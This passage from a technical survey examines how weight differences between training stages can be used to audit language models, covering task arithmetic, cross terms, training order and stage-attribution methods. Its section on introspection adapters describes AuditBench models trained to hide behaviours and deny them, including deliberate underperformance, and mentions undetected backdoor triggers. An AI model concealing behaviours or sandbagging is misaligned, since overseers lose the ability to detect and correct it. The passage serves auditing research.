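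Three of OLMo's directions concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Such prompts made up 0.10% of the SFT sample and 0.13% of the DPO sample. The directions came from a weight difference that covers both stages, so they can't show which stage taught the model about Midjourney. Measuring the weight difference separately for each stage would help. In Olmo 3 Instruct, a later model, the SFT change is so much larger than the DPO change that the top directions of the total would probably reveal almost nothing about DPO.

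This kind of audit can also find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor won't appear in any summary.

The version of Weight Watch that Bao and colleagues included in their tests of TRACE had an AUROC of 0.57 on the matched cases, close to chance. But their adapters changed only matrices that Weight Watch normally ignores, and their version compared weights without monitoring any activations, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

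### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, aim for a description in words. Their method, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour.
2. Write the correct answer to a question about each copy's training, such as "What topic were you trained on?"
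3. Train a single LoRA adapter so that each copy gives its correct answer when the adapter is attached.
4. Attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base, and ask the question.

In the main experiment, each copy learned to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a certain numerical code. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. In a second experiment, each copy learned to write news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model:

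| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapter identified topics without being given the code that revealed them, and did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. But each adapter was almost useless for the other kind of behaviour. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger code, but these got 0 of 100 right for each of five models. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour.

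#### Broader training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-weight Llama model and eight categories of behaviour, then used DPO to discourage invented reports. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An automated investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

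The adapters still produce many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that an adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training examples to models that don't have them. For instance, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that did this, but also in 16% of responses from models that didn't.

Even a correct report doesn't show that the behaviour came from the latest weight change, because an adapter can also report a behaviour that an earlier stage produced. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as base models for new adapters, so the hidden behaviour was present before the new fine-tuning. The adapters were never trained to report it, but they did so in 8% and 10% of responses. When the behaviour instead came from fine-tuning applied to the base model, the rates were 22% and 26%.

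Many safety problems are unplanned side effects, so no label exists in advance. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the safety of 213 public fine-tuned models changed from their base models, and uses these measurements as labels. Its adapter takes the outputs of the original weights and of the weight change as separate inputs, whereas earlier adapters received no separate signal for the change. The new adapter generally outperformed the earlier design, including on models and safety categories absent from its training.

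Yet when Yoshida and colleagues traced how the model produced its answer about whether it had become safer or riskier, the outputs of the original weights in late layers mattered most. Those outputs can still carry information about the fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the inputs those weights receive from earlier layers. But a model's answer may partly reflect its current behaviour rather than what changed.

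Labelled models are expensive to make. *WaXup* (2026) proposes averaging the weights of pairs of existing fine-tuned models to create extra training examples, on the assumption that the averaged model keeps the behaviours of both.

### From a reading to a responsible stage

Suppose a model with SFT and DPO stages complies with harmful requests, and an auditor wants to know which stage is responsible. The auditor first needs checkpoints from before and after each stage, because a score for the total update doesn't separate the stages. In the TRACE example, the total of (5, 7) could be the sum of an SFT delta of (3, 1), which scores 1, and a DPO delta of (2, 6), which scores 0. The total would be the same if the SFT delta were (2, 6) and the DPO delta were (3, 1).

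Each stage delta also needs suitable references. TRACE's references were all trained with SFT from the same base model. For a DPO stage, an auditor would probably have to train new references with DPO, starting from the SFT checkpoint. Bao and colleagues tested only SFT and left reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work.

Even if the SFT delta gets a high score, the final model's harmful compliance may come from another stage. DPO may have removed the compliance that SFT taught, while another part of the DPO data taught it again. Or the base model may have complied with harmful requests from the start. Finding out requires leaving out the SFT stage or changing its data, then running DPO again.

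TRACE's matched pairs are close to such an intervention. In a larger test, the team trained pairs of models on 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful questions. Attack success was 52 percentage points higher for the Llama model that learned to answer these questions than for the one that learned to refuse them. For Qwen, the gap was 21 points. The difference in responses caused these gaps, because the two training runs in each pair were otherwise the same. The TRACE score adds nothing to this causal evidence.

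The gaps measure the effect of training on answers rather than refusals. They may overstate the effect of leaving the harmful examples out, because training on refusals can itself make a model safer. The runs also ended with SFT, and a DPO stage might have made the gaps smaller or larger.

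## When the effects of weight changes add up, and when they do not

Stage deltas always add up to the total change in the weights. The *linearity assumption* is the claim that their effects on behaviour also add up. Researchers rely on it whenever they subtract a stage's delta and treat the resulting change in behaviour as that stage's share of the total.

To test the assumption, let b(θ) be the strength of a behaviour in a model with weights θ, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be two weight changes. The effect of Δ₁ alone is b(θ₀ + Δ₁) − b(θ₀), and the effect of Δ₂ alone is b(θ₀ + Δ₂) − b(θ₀). The *interaction* is what remains after subtracting both from their joint effect:

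I = b(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − b(θ₀ + Δ₁) − b(θ₀ + Δ₂) + b(θ₀)

The effects add up if the interaction, I, is zero. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) defines the interaction for a model's loss, but the definition works for any numerical measure. In a two-stage pipeline, three of the four models are existing checkpoints. The fourth is the base model plus the second stage's delta, so the test needs only one addition and one extra evaluation.

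Because of the interaction, the removal effects can add up to more or less than the total effect. Subtracting Δ₁ from the final weights removes both its own effect and the interaction, and so does subtracting Δ₂. The interaction is therefore counted twice, and the two removal effects add up to the total effect plus I. In the u × g example, the total effect and I are both 1, so the removal effects add up to 2. When either weight alone is enough to produce the behaviour, I is −1 and they add up to 0. The Shapley value splits the interaction evenly, which is why it gave each stage half in both cases.

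### The cross term

If the behaviour changes smoothly with the weights, a second-order expansion shows where the interaction comes from. Let ∇b be the gradient of the behaviour at θ₀ and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

b(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − b(θ₀) ≈ (∇b · Δ₁ + ½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁) + (∇b · Δ₂ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The first bracket depends only on Δ₁ and the second only on Δ₂. The last term, the *cross term*, disappears if either change is missing, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. The effects add up when the cross term is zero, even if each effect is nonlinear.

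In the u × g example, the gradient at (0, 0) and both brackets are zero. The cross term is 1, which accounts for the whole behaviour. The two deltas are orthogonal, so Δ₁ᵀΔ₂ is zero, but additivity requires Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ to be zero. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* makes the same point about orthogonal updates in general. It also gives an exact formula for the interaction, which is the average of Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ over the parallelogram whose corners are the four models.

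Cross terms are hard to avoid in a network with several layers, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. Suppose two layers multiply their input by 2 and then by 3. If one stage raises the first factor by 0.4 and another raises the second by 0.5, the combined factor rises from 6 to 8.4. The first change alone would add 1.2 and the second alone would add 1.0. The remaining 0.2 is the cross term, the product of the two changes. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) derives this term for updates from different models in different layers, and reports that keeping the updates small improves merging.

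The interaction is at most K‖Δ₁‖‖Δ₂‖, where K is the largest curvature in the parallelogram, so it shrinks if either change does. But halving a small Δ₂ halves both the interaction and Δ₂'s own first-order effect, so the ratio between them stays the same. RLVR's small weight changes are therefore no reason to expect its effects to be independent of SFT. If SFT moved the weights a long way, the effect of the RLVR delta could depend heavily on that move.

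For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to store, so researchers have to approximate the cross term. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) did this for two LoRA updates with different objectives by comparing their output directions, which were no more aligned than those of two random low-rank updates. This low alignment limits the cross term only if curvature is about the same in every direction. That assumption is doubtful for language models, because Shiromani's leverage values range from below 1 to more than 20,000.

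Whether effects add up also depends on how one measures the behaviour. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request start at −4, and each of two stages raises them by 2. The effects on the log-odds add up exactly. But the probability of refusal is 2% at first, 12% with either stage and 50% with both, so each stage alone adds 10 percentage points and the two together add 48. Pass-or-fail scores are harder still, because they jump at a threshold and the expansion needs second derivatives that change gradually. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) states this assumption explicitly to keep the error under control.

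### Weight disentanglement

Task arithmetic works well enough in practice to need an explanation. An early one was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change in a straight line. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP and proposed another explanation, *weight disentanglement*. A model has this property if each task vector changes its outputs only on that task's own inputs. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs D₁ and D₂, this means that

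- on inputs in D₁, adding α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ gives the same output as adding α₁τ₁ alone
- on inputs in D₂, it gives the same output as adding α₂τ₂ alone
- on all other inputs, the output is that of the original model.

Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs a² for pictures of digits and b³ for satellite images. One task vector changes only a, and another changes only b. The model is disentangled because each vector affects the output for only one kind of picture, even though neither output is linear in the weights. A model that outputs a + b for every picture is linear but not disentangled, because each vector changes the output for both kinds.

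Disentanglement therefore restricts the shape of each effect less than linearity does, but it places tighter limits on which inputs the effect can occur on. It also makes additivity trivial, because at most one vector affects the output for any given input.

To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the *disentanglement error*

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁(the predictions differ) + P₂(the predictions differ)

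P₁ is the share of the first task's inputs on which the model with both vectors predicts a different class from the model with only the first vector. P₂ is the same for the second task. If the predictions differ on 10% of the digits and 5% of the satellite images, the error is 0.15. The error measures whether the vectors act independently, not whether the predictions are accurate, so a prediction counts as different even if adding the other vector corrected a mistake.

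For the smallest of their three CLIP models, the error was low near the pretrained weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) found that a training penalty made the low-error region larger, with most of the remaining error at coefficients above 1. ExPO uses coefficients in that range, because it works by scaling a weight change to more than its original size. The 2026 paper describes such coefficients as never used in practice, which may be true of merging image classifiers.

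#### What happens without the nonlinear part

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the linear explanation by replacing each network with its *linearization*, which extends the slope at the pretrained weights in a straight line:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

For example, if f(w) = w² and w starts at 1, a change of 0.5 raises f to 2.25 but f_lin only to 2. A linearized model's outputs have no cross term. If task arithmetic used only the linear part of a network, putting the ordinary task vectors into the linearized model should work just as well.

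The addition test used the sum of eight task vectors. The negation test subtracted one vector at a time while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet. The team tuned the coefficient separately for each kind of model. These are the average accuracies for the smallest CLIP model:

| Model | Addition (%) | Addition, relative to single-task models (%) | Negation: accuracy on the removed task (%) |
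|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Same task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Linearized model, fine-tuned as such | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

Linearizing the trained models lowered accuracy after addition by 14 points, so ordinary task arithmetic also uses the nonlinear part of the network. But negation improved, with lower accuracy on the removed task and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The linearized model started out worse at each task but kept more of that ability after all eight vectors were added, so linearity does seem to reduce interference.

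The last row comes from fine-tuning the linearized model directly, so the task vectors can adapt to it. This improved both addition and negation, and the larger CLIP models also did better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Even so, the merged linearized model reached only 85.4% of the accuracy of the single-task models. This loss comes from task vectors that change the outputs for other tasks' images, since the effects on a linearized model's outputs add up exactly and leave no cross term. Additivity, which lets a researcher divide a behaviour among weight changes, therefore doesn't guarantee selectivity, which lets a developer remove one behaviour without affecting the rest. If a negation experiment removes a behaviour and leaves its controls unaffected, that is evidence of selectivity for those controls, but little evidence about whether two stages interact on the same behaviour.

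Disentanglement seems to develop during pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, the networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their individual tasks. Adding the task vectors together gave an average of only 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% before any training. So whether later weight changes have separate effects depends partly on earlier training.

Whether the effects of weight changes add up also depends on which weights a developer trains. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the attention modules, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. These modules behaved more linearly than the whole network. Accuracy after adding eight task vectors was 78.4%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 76.3% for linearized fine-tuning. The method also improved all seven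 reported scores for Flan-T5, a language model. On a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, the merged model's score rose from 59.3 to 86.8.

### What keeps tasks apart

Weight disentanglement describes a result without explaining it. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a cause, which they call *task-feature specialization*. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature. A model is specialized if its outputs on different tasks depend on sets of features that don't overlap. They prove that specialization is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal.

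The proof replaces the model with its linearization, which leaves out the cross term. It explains why one task vector might not disturb another task in a linear model, but it can't show that the nonlinear interactions are small. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already found that ordinary fine-tuning takes CLIP outside the linear range, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete specialization rarely occurs in practice.

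They report that the angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees, as evidence of the predicted geometry. This clustering alone is weak evidence that pretraining has separated the tasks, because random columns with 768 entries, the width of that model, would typically be only about two degrees from a right angle.

Their training method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being orthogonal and of length 1. It made the task vectors for different tasks more orthogonal to each other and improved both task addition and task negation. For the smallest CLIP model, accuracy after addition rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, and accuracy on the removed task after negation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

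The merged model's accuracy relative to the single-task models rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9%. For the largest CLIP model it reached 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that interference had almost vanished. Part of this gain is probably due to the single-task models becoming less accurate. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by its relative accuracy gives a rough average for the single-task models, which falls from about 91% to 78% for the smallest CLIP model. The penalty reduced interference, but it also seems to have limited how much each task vector improved the model on its own task.

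Developers who trained without such a penalty have no guarantee that their weight changes are disentangled, and comparing the changes may not show whether they are. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), some combinations of fine-tuned language models failed badly under every merging method tested. These failures correlated strongly with incompatibility between the models' internal representations and hardly at all with conflict between their weight changes.

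Interactions can also be favourable. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that fewer than half of the individual fine-tuned checkpoints scored higher than their base model, but adding the task vectors of several checkpoints could produce a model that outscored the base and all of the checkpoints. Some of this gain might come from adding each vector at reduced strength, if the vectors help at that strength but do harm at full strength.

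### Task vectors as gradients

The gradient argument for task arithmetic is exact for a single training step on the full data. After that step, adding the task vectors gives the same weights as training on all the tasks together. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens after further steps in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*.

Take two tasks, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the base weights and second-derivative matrices H_A and H_B. After one step of size η on its own task, model A is at θ₀ − ηg_A. Its gradient there is approximately g_A − ηH_A g_A, so after two steps its task vector is

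τ_A ≈ −2ηg_A + η²H_A g_A

The vector for B has the same form. In joint training, the first step moves the weights by −η(g_A + g_B), so both tasks influence where each one takes its second gradient. After two steps, joint training has changed the weights by

−2η(g_A + g_B) + η²(H_A + H_B)(g_A + g_B)

Subtracting this from τ_A + τ_B leaves

−η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

Joint training and adding separately trained task vectors give different weights because joint training computes each task's gradient at weights the other task has already changed. The difference combines the curvature of each task's loss with the gradient of the other's.

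An example with one weight shows the size of the effect. Let the losses be ½(w − 1)² for A and 2(w + 2)² for B, and start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The gradients at the start are −1 and 8, so A moves to 0.1 and B to −0.8. Adding the two changes gives −0.7, as does one joint step. On the second step, A moves to 0.19 and B to −1.28, which add up to −1.09. The joint gradient at −0.7 is −1.7 + 5.2 = 3.5, so joint training moves to −1.05. The curvatures are 1 and 4, and the formula gives the difference exactly: −0.01 × (1 × 8 + 4 × (−1)) = −0.04. (Zhou and colleagues' theorem prints the curvature term with a plus sign, but their derivation gives a minus sign, which fits this example.)

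With more steps, the two methods diverge further:

| Steps | Sum of the two task vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | −1.09 | −1.05 |
| 5 | −1.43 | −1.36 |
| 10 | −1.34 | −1.40 |
| Until both converge | −1.00 | −1.40 |

The sum of the two separate weight changes first goes further than joint training and then turns back. Training on task A alone ends at 1 and training on task B alone ends at −2, which add up to −1, while the lowest combined loss is at −1.4. The expansion describes the start of training well but not the end, and the paper's bound on the curvature term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

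Zhou and colleagues argue that the start of training matters most. In their image classification experiments, the first *epoch*, or pass through the data, contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. The gradients in the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Merging models trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

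But the theory covers gradient descent on the full data, where each epoch is one step. Ordinary training takes many small steps per epoch on different batches, and usually uses an optimizer such as Adam. The good results after one epoch are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they don't follow from it. Weight changes that keep a steady direction don't necessarily have additive effects either. Wang and colleagues found that weights move along nearly straight paths during RLVR, but the effects of two such changes could still interact.

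### Longer training

If curvature makes the sum of task vectors gradually diverge from the result of joint training, models that train for longer should be harder to combine. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested this on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained separate LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each adapter, they found the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss, then saved checkpoints at between 0.25 and 5 times that number.

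Kozodoi and colleagues measured the loss barrier between pairs of adapted models as the highest loss on the straight path between them minus the average of the two endpoint losses. This gives larger values than Song and Zheng's definition, which subtracts the higher endpoint loss. The barrier rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training duration. Kozodoi and colleagues call this barrier moderate and suggest that LoRA's low rank keeps the models in the same low-loss region. That explanation remains a guess, because all their runs used LoRA on a compressed base model and they had no comparison with full fine-tuning.

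A barrier of 0.35 is not negligible either. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it corresponds to a 30% lower average probability for the right token. Behaviour also changed considerably over the same range. When the team simply averaged the five adapters, average accuracy on the four non-safety domains was 14 to 23 points lower at five times the best duration than at the best duration. For the largest model, the averaged version refused 25.5% of harmful requests at the best duration and 6% at five times that duration.

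The method of combining the adapters mattered as much as the duration. At three times the best duration, the 4-billion-weight model built from the same set of adapters refused 17% of harmful requests with averaging, 50% with task arithmetic using a tuned coefficient, and 68.5% with TIES-Merging. A low refusal rate after one kind of weight arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the safety adapter contributed little.

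### Why training stages are a harder case

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that start from the same weights and have different inputs. Training stages usually meet neither condition.

Disentanglement requires separate inputs by definition, but SFT, DPO and RLVR often train on the same kinds of prompt. In Olmo 3, for example, both SFT and RLVR cover mathematics, code and chat. If a mathematics prompt belongs to both stages, disentanglement would require the final model to answer it exactly as the base model with only the SFT delta does, so RLVR would have no effect on an answer it was meant to improve. When stages act on the same prompts, disentanglement can't justify attribution by weight arithmetic, and researchers have to test directly whether the effects add up.

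Yuan and colleagues' results for SFT and RLVR on the same base model and data provide a rough test of whether the effects add up. Adding both vectors raised the average mathematics score by 28.8 points, while their separate gains sum to 51.6, so the interaction is −22.8 points. As a result, the effects of removing each vector from the pair sum to only 6 points, although either vector alone produces most of the 28.8-point gain.

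This overlap is unsurprising, since both kinds of training teach the model to solve the same problems and the scores may have been close to the most the model could reach. But the effects are far from additive, even though these were parallel task vectors from one base model, which should be an easier case for additivity than successive stages.

When training stages run in succession, each stage's delta depends on the weights it starts from. Part of the second stage's delta may exist only because the first stage came before it, but weight arithmetic attributes all of it to the second. The stages can therefore interact both when the first changes the second's delta and when the two deltas jointly affect behaviour. The first stage can change the second's delta through the data as well as the gradient, because in RLVR the model generates the responses it is trained on. *Understanding the Synergy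 between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the result depends on the order of the stages.

Different starting points also make the cosine similarity between stage deltas harder to interpret. *GRRR* (2026) found that the weight changes from SFT and reinforcement learning were considerably more aligned when both started from the same base model than when reinforcement learning followed SFT. In the sequential case, they were nearly orthogonal or pointed slightly in opposite directions.

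One possible reason is that SFT has already made the changes that both stages need. Suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0), SFT moves them to (1, 0), and reinforcement learning would move them to (1, 1) from either starting point. If both stages start from the base model, their changes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If reinforcement learning follows SFT, the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Stages that overlap can therefore have orthogonal deltas, so orthogonality alone doesn't show that the stages do unrelated things.

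Testing additivity also takes more work with more stages. SFT, DPO and RLVR have three deltas, which give eight combinations, counting the base model with none added. Four of these are saved checkpoints, from the base model to the final one. The other four, such as the base model plus only the DPO delta, are models that training never produced. They may fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, for instance if a model without SFT never learned the answer format. A large interaction could then reflect a broken model more than a real dependence between the stages.

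The removal effect can differ from the rerun effect even when effects are perfectly additive. If the behaviour's strength in the earlier one-weight example equals the value of the weight, the interaction is zero and the effects of stages A and B add up exactly. But A's removal effect is 2 and its rerun effect is 1.

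## Why a stage's effect depends on what came before it

Each training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. An earlier stage can therefore change what a later one learns, and a later stage can bring out something that an earlier one built. In both cases, a stage's weight difference only partly explains the behaviour that appears after that stage.

### Training in two orders

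Suppose a model takes one gradient step of size η on objective A and then one on objective B. As before, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights θ₀, and H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, so after the step on B the weights are

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

In the reverse order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. The difference between the two final models is therefore

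θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is called the *Lie bracket* of the two gradients. It contains the same two products that make joint training differ from the sum of two task vectors, but here one is subtracted from the other.

The one-weight example from the previous section shows the effect. The losses are ½(w − 1)² for A and 2(w + 2)² for B, the weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

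| Order | After first step | After second step | A's delta | B's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | −0.74 | +0.10 | −0.84 |
| B, then A | −0.80 | −0.62 | +0.18 | −0.80 |

Swapping the order changes B's delta by only 5%, but A's delta is almost twice as large when A comes second, because B has moved the weight further from A's optimum. The formula gives the exact gap between the endpoints: 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 8) = −0.12.

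For two losses of this shape, the size of the bracket is the product of the two curvatures and the distance between the optima, here 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, so order makes no difference if the optima coincide. Order also makes no difference if both losses are linear, because then neither gradient changes with the weight. With many weights, it makes no difference if the two objectives share no weights.

Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and training converges to 1 in stage A and to −2 in stage B. If each stage trains until it converges, the last stage determines the final weight, which is −2 after A then B and 1 after B then A. In the first order, A's delta is +1, so subtracting it from the final weight gives −3. But rerunning training without A would still end at −2, so by that measure A has no effect on the final weight.

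### Order effects in language models

In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) tested the formula on four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using six kinds of training text, including code, news and legal documents. For each pair of kinds, Sweeney trained a model for one step on each, in both orders, and calculated the bracket from the base model. If the formula holds, the difference between the two resulting models should point along the bracket, and swapping the models should reverse the sign. The sign correctly identified which model came from which order in 66 of 72 cases, compared with about 36 expected from guessing.

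This test needs a model trained in each order, but developers normally run the stages in only one. A version that uses only the final model was right in 78% of cases for one of the four models and no better than guessing for the other three.

The trace of training order also faded quickly. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, Sweeney trained both versions further on the same batches of a third kind of text. After 4 more steps, the component of their difference along the bracket had fallen to a median of 27% of its original value, and after 16 steps to 7%. The two versions could still have differed in other directions.

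The effect of training order can be concentrated in a few words, in which case it would barely change an average score. When Sweeney gave less weight in training to the ten tokens predicted to contribute most to the effect, the loss gap between the two training orders shrank by a median of 32%. Doing the same for equally common tokens with almost no predicted effect shrank the gap by 0.2%.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured how small the steps have to be before order stops mattering. They trained LoRA adapters on nine models with 82 million to 7 billion weights, then took steps on pairs of language tasks in both orders. Their measure is the distance between the two endpoints as a share of the total weight change. For small steps it is approximately ηκ, where

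κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

In the one-weight example, κ is 12/7 (about 1.7), so the order effect reaches 10% of the total change at a step size of about 0.06.

In the real models, the step size that produced a 10% order effect varied about a thousandfold across models and task pairs. In more than a third of these combinations, the gradient still accurately predicted how a single update of that size would change the loss. The order of two updates can therefore matter even when the effect of each one alone is predictable.

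So far, the formula explains order effects on known data much better than it predicts them on new data. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculated both sides of the formula from the same training examples, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.002. But when they calculated the bracket from one sample, trained on a second and evaluated on a third, the bracket failed to predict the effect on the tasks. Sweeney's results are somewhat more encouraging, since brackets from separate batches shared 93% to 97% of the 20 most affected tokens.

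The formula is also local, and conditions change during a long stage. In a companion paper, *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the main directions of a task's gradients drifted substantially within 100 steps. A bracket calculated at the start of a stage with thousands of steps may therefore give little information about where that stage ends.

#### The optimizer's memory

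Most of these tests used plain gradient descent, which keeps no record of earlier steps. Adam and its variant AdamW keep running averages of past gradients. Both papers cite Sweeney's earlier result that these averages can make order effects proportional to η instead of η², so the effects shrink more slowly as steps get smaller.

Suppose the gradients are always −1 for A and 8 for B, so there is no curvature. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then ends at −0.70 in either order. With momentum that keeps 0.9 of the previous velocity, the first gradient also contributes 0.9 of its value to the second step. A then B ends at −0.1 × (1.9 × (−1) + 8) = −0.61, and B then A ends at −0.1 × (1.9 × 8 − 1) = −1.42. This gap of 0.81 is almost seven times the gap that curvature produced.

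Zhang and colleagues removed this carry-over by resetting the optimizer between stages when they retrained models to check their estimates. Even without a reset, old gradients soon fade from the optimizer's averages, so the effect should be strongest around the boundary between stages. Still, the formula for plain gradient descent predicts the results of AdamW training poorly. Sweeney reports that it predicted the better order in only 57% of cases after 20 steps.

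### Four stages in a row

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from complete training stages. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen base model first on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following instructions. The search and shop stages each used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, while the other two used only reinforcement learning.

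They also trained separate copies of the base model on each task alone. We can therefore compare what the same training did from two different starting points. Each entry gives the score before and after the training:

| Training | Test | From the base model | In the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Shop tasks | 3.5 → 33.2 | 2.0 → 34.0 |
| Shop | Search questions | 13.3 → 19.3 | 45.2 → 14.6 |
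| Instructions | Instruction following | 46.0 → 86.2 | 41.3 → 84.8 |
| Instructions | Search questions | 13.3 → 26.4 | 14.6 → 33.5 |
| Instructions | Competition mathematics | 6.5 → 0.0 | 6.0 → 10.2 |

Shop training had almost the same effect on its own task from either starting point, but its side effects were very different. It raised the search score by 6 points when applied to the base model and lowered it by 31 points when applied after the search stage. This is partly because the base model had little search ability to lose.

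The mathematics scores are harder to explain this way, because the two models started with nearly the same score, yet instruction training reduced one to zero and raised the other. The model in the sequence had scored 25.8 after its mathematics stage, so some of that ability may have survived the shop stage without showing in the score. The test is small, and the four-point gain could be partly chance, but two checkpoints with nearly equal scores can still respond differently to the same training.

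The search score also rose by 19 points during the instruction stage, which contained no search training. Much of this rise may be a general benefit of learning to follow instructions, because the same training raised the base model's search score by 13 points. The rest may be recovery of the ability that shop training had suppressed.

#### A similar change with the opposite effect

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues collected good answers from the four specialist models and ran SFT on them twice, once starting from the base model and once from the final model of the sequence. The two runs moved the weights in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77 between the weight changes, compared with 0.05 for SFT on unrelated tasks.

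The effects on behaviour differed. In one version of the experiment, SFT brought the two models to comparable instruction-following scores, raising the base model's from 46.0 to 61.6 and lowering the final model's from 84.8 to 54.0. Even accurate knowledge of a stage's weight change is therefore not enough to tell whether the stage helped or harmed an ability.

#### Why later checkpoints look alike

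Wang and colleagues also subtracted the base model's weights from each of the sequence's four checkpoints and compared the differences. The weight differences after the shop and instruction stages had a cosine of 0.98 with each other. The difference after the search stage had a cosine of 0.57 with both of them and 0.22 with the difference after the mathematics stage. The mathematics difference had a cosine of only 0.08 with the shop and instruction differences.

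These numbers mostly reflect how the differences overlap. Suppose three stages each change a different weight, by 1, 3 and 0.5. Their stage deltas, (1, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5), are orthogonal. Measured from the base model, the checkpoints are at (1, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 0.5). The last two have a cosine of 0.99 because the third stage adds little to the changes from the first two. The first and second have a cosine of 0.32.

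Wang and colleagues isolated the change that reinforcement learning made to the weights in each of four stages. The cosine between any two of these changes was at most 0.004 in absolute value. That is still several hundred times the typical cosine between two random changes in a model of this size, but it means the changes were very close to being at right angles. The team concludes that each kind of task moves the weights in an essentially independent direction.

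Even when two weight changes point in independent directions, the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose search training changes one set of weights so that the model writes its queries in a particular format. A later stage changes different weights so that the model uses a format the search engine can't read. The two changes have no weights in common, so their cosine is zero, but the second disables the first.

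The instruction stage is the best test of this in the sequence because it used only reinforcement learning, so its isolated weight change covers the whole stage. That change was nearly orthogonal to the other three, yet the search score rose by 19 points and the shop score fell from 34.0 to 29.6. However, the comparison leaves out the SFT parts of the search and shop stages, and the instruction stage's change could overlap with those.

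### Gains that do not survive the next stage

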